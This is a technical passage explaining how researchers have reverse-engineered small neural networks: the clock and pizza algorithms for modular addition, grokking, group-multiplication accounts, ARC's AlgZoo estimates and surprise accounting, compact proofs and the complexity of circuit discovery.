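The trained network places the numbers around several circles, each with a different spacing. Each spacing has a frequency k, and the angle between one number and the next is w = 2πk/113, so the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the result wraps around automatically because a full turn leads back to the start.

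The network has the coordinates of a and b, not their angles. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons compute these two values. The last set of parameters then compares them with the position of each candidate answer c:

score of c = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

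A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Suppose the clock has only seven hours, with a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. The numbers are then about 51.4 degrees apart. The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

(−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2, the right answer. The scores are:

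| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score about 0.9985, only 0.0015 less than the right one. Changing the frequency leaves this gap the same but changes which wrong answers come close. At k = 14, the closest wrong answers are 8 places away from the right one, because 14 × 8 is 112, one less than 113. At k = 35, an answer 8 places away scores −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies puts that answer far below the right one.

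The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

### Four kinds of evidence

Nanda and colleagues began by examining regular patterns in the network. Fourier analysis splits any sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and a sequence of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. Random embeddings would contain all 56, but the trained embeddings contained only six in significant amounts, and later parts of the network used five of these. The activity of the attention heads and neurons also rose and fell periodically as a or b increased.

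The parameters that connect the neurons to the scores also fitted the proposed method. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced them with an error of under 0.55%. If the network uses this method, the combinations of neurons that feed these waves should compute cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each combination.

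Individual neurons were also fairly simple. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Each of these neurons affected the scores almost entirely through the sine and cosine of its own frequency.

Such patterns could be by-products of some other computation, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured the loss.

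| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons that feed the five frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove every frequency except the five from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
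| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten combinations. Several of the other changes reduced the loss, which suggests that they removed mostly noise. These results are stronger evidence than a formula that merely gives the same answers, because the researchers replaced parts of the network with the formula and the rest kept working. However, the account fits 79 of the neurons poorly, and it does not fully explain how neurons that only add their inputs and cut off negative sums help to produce products of sines and cosines.

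Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with different random seeds. All four used the same method, so an explanation of one network applied to the others in outline, but the details differed. Each of the four used only three or four frequencies, and mostly different ones.

The method also appears in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary instead of using attention. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that one such network learned to add modulo 113 with six frequencies. With any one frequency removed, it still got at least 99.4% of its answers right, because the others could make up for the loss. Its accuracy fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four removed, and 0.885%, the same as guessing, with all six removed.

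### Sudden success on new pairs

The transformer soon got every training pair right while still failing on the others. After about 10,000 training steps, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late and sudden generalisation grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished method, they could look for its parts in earlier versions of the network. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about step 9,400, removing those frequencies harmed its answers on the training pairs more and more, so it was already shifting to the finished method, although its results on pairs it had not seen had not yet improved. Those results improved in the next stage, as the network lost what it had memorised.

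Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common addition to training that continually shrinks the parameters. The circular method works with smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, there was no delay.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that much of the method can be present in networks that never generalise. The researchers trained some networks on data with so many wrong answers that the networks got only 0.40% of answers right. They then measured where each neuron's wave began and used these measurements to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. Some of this accuracy comes from the perfect waves the researchers supplied, but the measurements must have contained most of the information needed to add. *On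 the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes grokking as a gradual process, in which weight decay removes unneeded frequencies.

Researchers understand how this method works better than they understand why training finds it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because they can represent modular addition, and tries to derive the network's choice of frequencies from the training data. Stein and Raidl's pessimism about understanding how networks learn may therefore be partly justified even here, but Nanda and colleagues were still able to explain what this network had learned.

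### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the clock algorithm and found that similar networks can add in another way. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention and used the clock algorithm. The second had fixed attention that weighted both numbers equally. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint of the points for a and b.

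A clock face shows why the halfway point is useful. The hours 1 and 3 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies towards 2. The hours 12 and 4 add up to 16, which is also 4 o'clock, and their halfway point lies towards 2 as well. The hours 10 and 6 also add up to 16, and their halfway point lies towards 8, on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the lines cut the face into slices like a pizza. The network has to compute which slices contain the halfway point.

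This fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The hours 11 and 5 add up to 4 o'clock and 12 and 6 add up to 6 o'clock, but both halfway points are at the centre. The scores show the same weakness:

clock score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite on a circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but at k = 1 the factor falls to 0.027 for numbers 29 places apart. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another, so the network combines several circles. With only one circle, it got just 32.8% of answers right.

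Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so changing either should have the same effect. The two effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the other network.

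To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, they trained many networks with attention fixed to varying degrees. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily, while the clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can supply. As expected, networks with weak attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention tended to use the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm.

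Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer networks that got every test pair right, only 34% had embeddings that met the researchers' strict standard for a circle. In networks with two to four layers, the figure was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Their results therefore support two explanations of particular networks, but don't show that people understand every network that can add.

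### A dispute about shuffles

The numbers in modular addition form what mathematicians call a group, a collection of things that combine according to certain rules. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form another. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single algorithm for all such groups. The algorithm represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To score a candidate c, it multiplies the matrices for a, b and the reverse of c, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This total is largest when c is the right answer, because the reverse of c then exactly undoes the combined effect of a and b. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the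 total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

Their evidence resembled that of Nanda and colleagues. In a network trained on the 120 shuffles, the algorithm's predictions explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Replacing neurons with the entries of the predicted matrices reduced the loss by 70%, and removing the main set of entries raised it from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Networks trained on seven groups all seemed to use the algorithm, but networks trained on the same group often used different matrices.

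Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up but found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. Instead, nearly every neuron sorted the shuffles into cosets, which are sets whose members have something in common, such as putting the same object in the same place.

For example, one neuron receives one number from each of the two shuffles, and the numbers cancel whenever the combined shuffle puts object 5 in first place. If the neuron is active, object 5 must be somewhere else. There are 25 object-place pairs, so 25 such tests can identify any shuffle.

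On this account, a neuron misses some of the cases it should rule out, because it outputs zero when its sum is negative as well as when the numbers cancel. The account therefore predicted that replacing negative sums with their absolute values would reduce the loss. When Stander and colleagues did this in 128 networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix algorithm gave no reason to expect this improvement. They concluded that even for such a simple task it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

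In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. Their own explanation is geometric. Every shuffle of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its four corners. For five objects, the networks often use a similar figure with five corners in four dimensions, with at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners, including each corner paired with itself.

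This also explained why networks preferred one kind of four-by-four matrix to another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled to find. The preferred kind needs at least 25 neurons, and the other needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got similar results, so passing those tests was weak evidence for the account. Wu and colleagues tested their own explanation more strictly, by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

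### One template for several algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, the pizza and several other solutions are versions of one general procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose an hour on a twelve-hour clock leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. The first remainder limits the hour to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second limits it to 2, 6 or 10, so it must be 10.

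The theorem cannot split addition modulo 113 this way, because 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues think networks do something similar using groups with blurred edges. At frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8 and 105 are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron tuned to that frequency responds to them similarly. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours on its own circle, and only the right answer fits well on all the circles.

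They also proved how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random and weights them equally. Let n be the modulus and m the number of frequencies. The right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. For a modulus of a million, 13 are enough. The number of frequencies McCracken and colleagues found in trained networks grew about as slowly.

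They tested the account in networks with one to four layers, and in most settings they could replace the neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. The result is compatible with the earlier distinctions. The general procedure describes how the frequencies together single out an answer, while the clock and pizza algorithms describe different ways of combining a and b at each frequency. Someone who knew only the general procedure would not know that one of these networks has trouble with opposite numbers.

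One-layer networks without trainable embeddings use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### Multiplication in the right order

For a while, multiplication modulo a prime seemed to be a harder case. In 2024, Furuta and colleagues looked for waves in transformers that had learned it and found every frequency present, with no small set standing out. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the waves were there but that earlier researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

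The right order comes from powers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The power with exponent 5 is the number 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. If the exponents add up to 6 or more, we subtract 6. Mathematicians call the exponent a discrete logarithm. It turns multiplication into addition on a clock with one hour fewer.

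Nguyen trained a transformer of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply modulo 113. No frequencies stood out in the embeddings when the numbers were analysed in their usual order, but four did when the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm. With the same reordering, the number of neurons found to respond mainly to a single frequency rose from none to 496 of 512. The network had apparently learned to place each number according to its discrete logarithm and then add angles as on the clock. Its embeddings could store a separate position for each of the 112 numbers, so it did not need a general way to calculate discrete logarithms.

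Nguyen found the same structure for ten primes and, modulo 113, with about 80% of random seeds. The evidence is patterns in the parameters and activations, and doesn't include the ablations that Nanda and colleagues used to check their findings. But the account is more plausible because Doshi and colleagues had earlier derived a set of parameters for this task mathematically and found discrete logarithms in it.

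The earlier researchers missed a short description that apparently existed. Their measurements were correct, but a regular wave looks like noise when its points are in scrambled order.

### What the investigators already knew

Training produced the clock algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' network without anyone writing it in, and people could still understand it, so training alone does not make a network inscrutable. A few lines of trigonometry and a list of five frequencies describe most of the main computation, which is far shorter than a list of the network's 225,000 parameters.

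However, this case is unusually favourable because the task has an exact specification and a known method. The researchers could also check the network on every possible input, which nobody can do with photographs or conversations. Stander and colleagues list this among their advantages, along with a small network and a well-developed mathematical theory of the task. Even so, two careful teams disagreed about the same kind of network.

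People can understand a procedure that they first met inside a network. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the matrix algorithm they found, and Zhong and colleagues presented the pizza algorithm as new. The investigators did already have the mathematical concepts to describe these algorithms, such as waves, matrices and cosets.

Finding the structure in the multiplication network depended on having the right concept. The network seemed to have no simple structure until Nguyen listed the numbers by discrete logarithm, an idea mathematicians have used for centuries. Researchers studying a network that recognises faces or gives helpful answers have no comparable theory of the task to guide their search.

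## How to tell whether an explanation is complete

Nanda and colleagues explained most of their modular addition network, but their account fits 79 of its 512 neurons poorly. Some people would call that a complete explanation and others a good start. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for a stricter test in much smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, collects networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks with an exact specification. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put a lot of work into one with 432 parameters but does not fully understand it.

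The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The recurrent networks for this task update a few neurons after reading each number, and at the end they score every position in the list. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. ARC draws the numbers at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are negative.

### Ten parameters

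The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis shows how to build a perfect version by hand. Let x be the number the network is reading, and let the neurons p and q start at zero:

```
new p = max(0, x − p + q)
new q = max(0, p − q − x)
score of position 1 = p − q
score of position 2 = q − p
```

For the list 5, 3, the first step gives p = 5 and q = 0. The second step gives p = max(0, 3 − 5) = 0 and q = max(0, 5 − 3) = 2. Position 2 correctly gets the higher score, because 3 is the smaller number. At the end, one neuron holds how far the second number exceeds the first, and the other holds how far the first exceeds the second. The six-parameter network for finding distances computes the same two quantities.

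The trained network works in a similar way, but its parameters have less tidy values. Suppose that after the number 5, the neurons respond to a second number x like this:

p = max(0, x − 4.5)

q = max(0, 5.5 − x)

If x is below 4.5, only q is active and the network correctly chooses position 2. If x is above 5.5, only p is active and it correctly chooses position 1. In between, both neurons are active and the answer depends on which is larger. They are equal at x = 5, exactly where the answer should change. But if the 5.5 were 5.6, the answer would change at 5.05, and the network would get the list 5, 5.03 wrong.

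We can picture every possible list as a point on a plane, with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The network divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them only one neuron is active, and the signs and rough sizes of the parameters guarantee the right answer. The other two lie along the diagonal where the two numbers are equal. There both neurons are active, and the difference between the scores is

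a × first number − b × second number,

where a and b depend on the parameters. The network is always right in these wedges only if a equals b. ARC found that they agree to within about one part in 2,048.

This is enough to calculate how often the network fails. Its answer changes along a line whose slope differs from the diagonal's by about 1/2,048, which puts an angle of about 1/4,096 radians between the two lines. Lists in the two thin slivers between the lines get the wrong answer. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, and a full circle has 2π radians, so the error rate is

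2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

### Estimating accuracy and counting surprises

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this kind of calculation a mechanistic estimate. It derives the network's accuracy from its parameters, whereas sampling means running the network on random lists and assuming that it does equally well on the rest. ARC's Michael Winer illustrates the difference with the question of what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If 520 out of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that each number independently has a 50% chance. The 1,000 results would then move the estimate only to about 50.000002%, because on that assumption they give no information about the unchecked numbers.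 Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

One of ARC's two standards for an explanation is that, for the same amount of computation, a mechanistic estimate should come at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling does, measured by the average squared error. The mechanistic estimate for the ten-parameter network easily meets this standard, because it takes a handful of steps, while sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to be as precise. Since one estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests testing a method on many copies of a network with random noise added to the parameters.

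The other standard, surprise accounting, measures how many coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained or has to take for granted. A fact with a probability of one half counts as one bit of surprise, and a fact with a probability of one in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. ARC's explanation of the ten-parameter network relies on these facts:

- The ten parameters have the right signs: 10 bits.
- Each of the four parameters that carry activity from one step to the next is larger or smaller than 1, as required: 4 bits.
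- In each of the four wedges with one active neuron, the right one of a and b is larger: 4 bits.
- In each of the other two wedges, a and b agree to within one part in 2,048: 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, and the network's accuracy adds almost nothing to it because the calculation predicts that accuracy closely. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. If training in effect picked out one network in 2⁴⁰, we should expect 40 bits of surprising facts about it. A larger total would mean that some of the coincidences listed in the explanation have a common cause that the explanation leaves out. ARC cannot measure the optimisation exactly, but considers 40 bits plausible, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal.

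Surprise accounting also excludes explanations that merely list cases. ARC checked the wedges one by one here, but the number of such regions grows exponentially as a network takes more steps. Checking them all would soon take more bits than the parameters contain, and an explanation that long is no better than a printout of the network.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, reads three numbers and gets 98.5% of lists right. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's parameters to handle several regions at once. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it has more or less a full understanding, though it is less sure of this than it is for the ten-parameter network. The analysis also led to an improved, hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time.

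With 432 parameters, the next network ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. It is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Sixteen neurons that can each be on or off at ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, so even if most of them never occur, nobody can go through them all. ARC looked for features instead. It found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons, and that they approximately follow these rules:

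```
new n2 = n2 + n4
new n4 = max(0, x − n2 − n4)
```

On a list that begins 3, 1, 7, 5, they behave as follows:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it.

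Neurons 6 and 7 use these values:

```
new n6 = max(0, n2 − x)
new n7 = max(0, n2 + n4 − x)
```

When the network reads the 5, n2 is still 3 and n4 is 4, so n6 becomes 0 and n7 becomes 2. Adding the 5 back to each gives 5 and 7. The 7 is the largest number so far, and the 5 is the largest if we leave out the number just before the latest one. Leaving out that number lowers the maximum, so that number must be the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. Neuron 1 does the same for the number one place further back.

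ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima. It has 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time. However, it does not explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons. ARC could not match most of those 16 to neurons in the hand-built network. The hand-built network also has more parameters (726, counted the same way), though they follow a much simpler pattern.

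Most of the 11 neurons that ARC has not explained have many strong connections, which makes them harder to study in small groups. The rules above are also approximations, and their errors matter more for neurons that build on several others. Most importantly, ARC has not been able to use what it knows to estimate the 95.3% well. It has set this as an open challenge, and says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

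### Progress on the challenge

Some people took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in these neurons, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. The commenter only partly understood how the parameters produce this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

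Another commenter, Martin Keane, found that the network gets every list right if all the numbers except the two largest are set to zero. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Keane also proposed a way the network could store positions. As it reads, the joint activity of its neurons moves along a spiral, and the output parameters convert the angle into scores. An adjustment about a quarter of the size helps distinguish the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest.

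When asked to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step for given positions of the two largest numbers. Once the active neurons are known, the remaining steps are linear and much easier to analyse. However, the discussion doesn't contain an estimate of the accuracy on ordinary lists, where the smaller numbers interfere. Keane's account also relies partly on patterns observed while running the network, but ARC's standard requires deriving them from the parameters.

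ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for estimating a random network's average output without running the network. The method approximates the distribution of activations in one layer, uses that to approximate the distribution in the next, and so on. For networks with four layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

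The method assumes that activations follow a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects trained networks to be much harder, though it had earlier reported some progress on those with two layers. The result for random networks also shows that an estimate can be good without revealing an algorithm, because a random network has not learned one.

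### Proving a minimum accuracy

An estimate can be wrong, so people sometimes prefer a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They used an explanation of how these networks work to prove that each network's accuracy is above a certain level.

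The explanation is simple. Attention gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each step up, and the network copies whatever gets the most weight. The more of this explanation a proof uses, the less calculation it needs. On average, the proofs gave these results:

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million lists | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
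| Treat the network's parts separately and check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on attention taking a weighted average. To show that a network is right about 7, 12, 50, 20, it is enough to check simpler lists with the same largest and last numbers, such as 7, 7, 50, 20 and 12, 12, 50, 20. There are far fewer of these simpler lists.

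The networks are the same in all three rows and make no more mistakes in one than in another. The guarantee falls because of what Gross and colleagues have to assume about the parts that the proof doesn't cover in detail. Ordinary ablation sets an unexplained part to zero or to its average, but they set it to whatever values would do the most damage, because a proof has to hold even then.

Small gaps in an explanation can therefore ruin a guarantee based on it. The parameters that control attention form several tables of numbers, each closely following a simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues replaced each table with its pattern and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't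 build up. If so, part of a network's success could lack a short explanation even when its main algorithm has one.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends compact proofs for grading any account of a network's mechanism. A higher guarantee indicates accuracy, and a shorter proof indicates simplicity. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. But a low guarantee can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it just leaves out many small errors that happen to be harmless.

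ARC funded this work and also wants to use knowledge of a network's internals to verify how it will behave. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a looser kind of mathematical explanation for this. An estimate can assume that unexplained errors are typical instead of assuming the worst about them. This usually brings the estimate closer to the truth, but it is no longer a guarantee.

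### Several explanations that pass the same test

Ablation is much easier than either a proof or a mechanistic estimate. To test a proposed circuit, researchers typically switch off everything else and check whether the network's behaviour survives. They may also check that the circuit contains everything the network uses and nothing superfluous. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that under one popular version of these tests, a circuit can pass all three even though a smaller circuit inside it does too, and removing parts from an incomplete circuit can make it count as complete.

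An explanation has to identify both an algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out, and either can be ambiguous. Suppose we give the six-parameter network only zeros and ones. At its ideal setting, it outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. Neuron p is active when the inputs are 1 and 0, and neuron q when they are 0 and 1. They are never active together, so the last step can be described equally well as "p or q" or as "exactly one of p and q".

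If we now duplicate each neuron and count any output above 0.5 as a yes, one copy of p and one copy of q are enough to get every answer right, so four circuits tie for smallest. The last step of each can be described in two ways, so eight explanations match the network's answers perfectly. Real networks contain similar redundancy, as Rangamani's network did with its six frequencies.

Further experiments can eliminate some of the eight explanations. If we force p and q to be active together, the output is 2, which still counts as a yes, so "p or q" is right and "exactly one" is wrong. Measuring activations across the whole network would also show that both copies take part. So some of the ambiguity comes from weak tests rather than from the network. But p and q are never active together naturally, so the first experiment rules out "exactly one" only if we think an explanation should cover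 combinations that never occur naturally.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the network's intermediate results as well as its outputs, which would rule out ARC's 22-neuron network as an explanation of the trained one. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, which researchers can approach more or less closely.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there need not be one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists may treat a neuron's firing as a single event when they study a brain circuit, and as the result of many ion channels opening and closing when they study the cell. Neither description is more correct, and the best way to divide a network likewise depends on what researchers want to do, such as control its outputs or predict how it will generalise.

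Most of the examples fit both positions. The clock algorithm and McCracken and colleagues' more general procedure are compatible, and several compatible explanations don't make a network opaque. The matrix and coset accounts of the networks that combine shuffles did conflict. A conflict that no experiment could settle would be more worrying, but further experiments helped with this one.

### How hard it is to search for circuits

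Testing an explanation requires having one, and the number of candidates grows quickly. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons that might form a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked which searches a computer could complete without trying a large share of them. They studied networks made of layers of ordinary neurons, which are also a component of transformers. Some of their results are:

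| What to find | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size that gives the network's output for one input | Intractable |
| A circuit below a given size that does so for every input | Intractable, and probably harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output for one input | Intractable |
| A circuit that gives the network's output for one input, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Tractable |
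| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of examples and not to another | Tractable |

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. No known method solves such problems in a time that always stays below some fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists think none exists. The difficulty remains if we limit the number of layers, or if we accept a circuit whose size is within a fixed amount of the smallest possible.

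The tractable search for a circuit is much less demanding. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the right output and depends on that neuron, but it may include many others that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automatic method also removes parts one at a time and keeps those that matter. They think this explains why the method finds interesting circuits, and why these circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

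Worst-case results concern the hardest networks, and training might produce easier ones. Engineers routinely solve large instances of some NP-hard problems, such as finding values that make a long logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several circuit searches involving a single input can be translated efficiently into that problem, so software that solves it might also help find circuits. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against this. Work on better searches continues, including work on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026).

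The results are also about finding a circuit of a given size, but people can understand a mechanism without having its shortest description. Once someone has found a circuit, checking that it works for a particular input takes only one run.

The difficulty with the 432-parameter network is explaining what all 16 of its neurons do together. Keane found that switching off almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy, so there may be no small circuit to find. Intractability does not explain the difficulty here either, because the neurons have only 65,536 subsets and a computer can try them all.

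### Whether a small network can be opaque

Finding the second-largest number has an exact specification and a method that a child could follow, but ARC's researchers could not fully explain a 432-parameter network that does it fairly well. An exact specification therefore does not guarantee a transparent network, even when people know how to do the task themselves.

This casts doubt on Søgaard's hypothesis that experts can always say why, in general, a small model gives the outputs it does. A patient person with a calculator could follow how the network produces a single answer, since it takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. But a list of multiplications is not a general account, and at present the general accounts cover only some of the neurons or some of the network's behaviour. Søgaard could reasonably reply that experts may be able to explain the network even though they have not done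 so yet. The hypothesis is then hard to test unless we also say how long experts may try.

By ARC's standards, the network is clearly not understood, but those standards are stricter than the ones people usually apply. A mechanic can understand a car engine without being able to calculate from its design how often it will fail to start. ARC's standards also do not require that the explanation make sense to a person, so a computer could meet them with a calculation that nobody could follow. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents matching sampling as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. ARC itself describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability".

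The choice of standard also affects the comparison with modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 500 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network, yet people understand it better in the ordinary sense. It makes almost no mistakes, so describing a correct algorithm explains much of its accuracy. The smaller network gets about one list in 21 wrong. Describing how it uses running maxima may explain why it is usually right, but predicting its accuracy also requires accounting for its mistakes, which depend on the combined effect of many small errors.

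ARC argues that since large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, fully understanding the small networks trained on them is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is persuasive if full understanding means predicting how often a model will fail, but less so for more modest aims, such as finding out which features an image network uses to recognise a dog, which don't require accounting for every error.

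## Mechanisms recovered from networks trained without a written rule

Researchers gave small networks tasks such as adding on a clock face because they could state those tasks exactly. People also train networks for jobs nobody can program by hand, like sorting photographs or continuing any text. In a few cases, researchers have worked out how part of such a network operates.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

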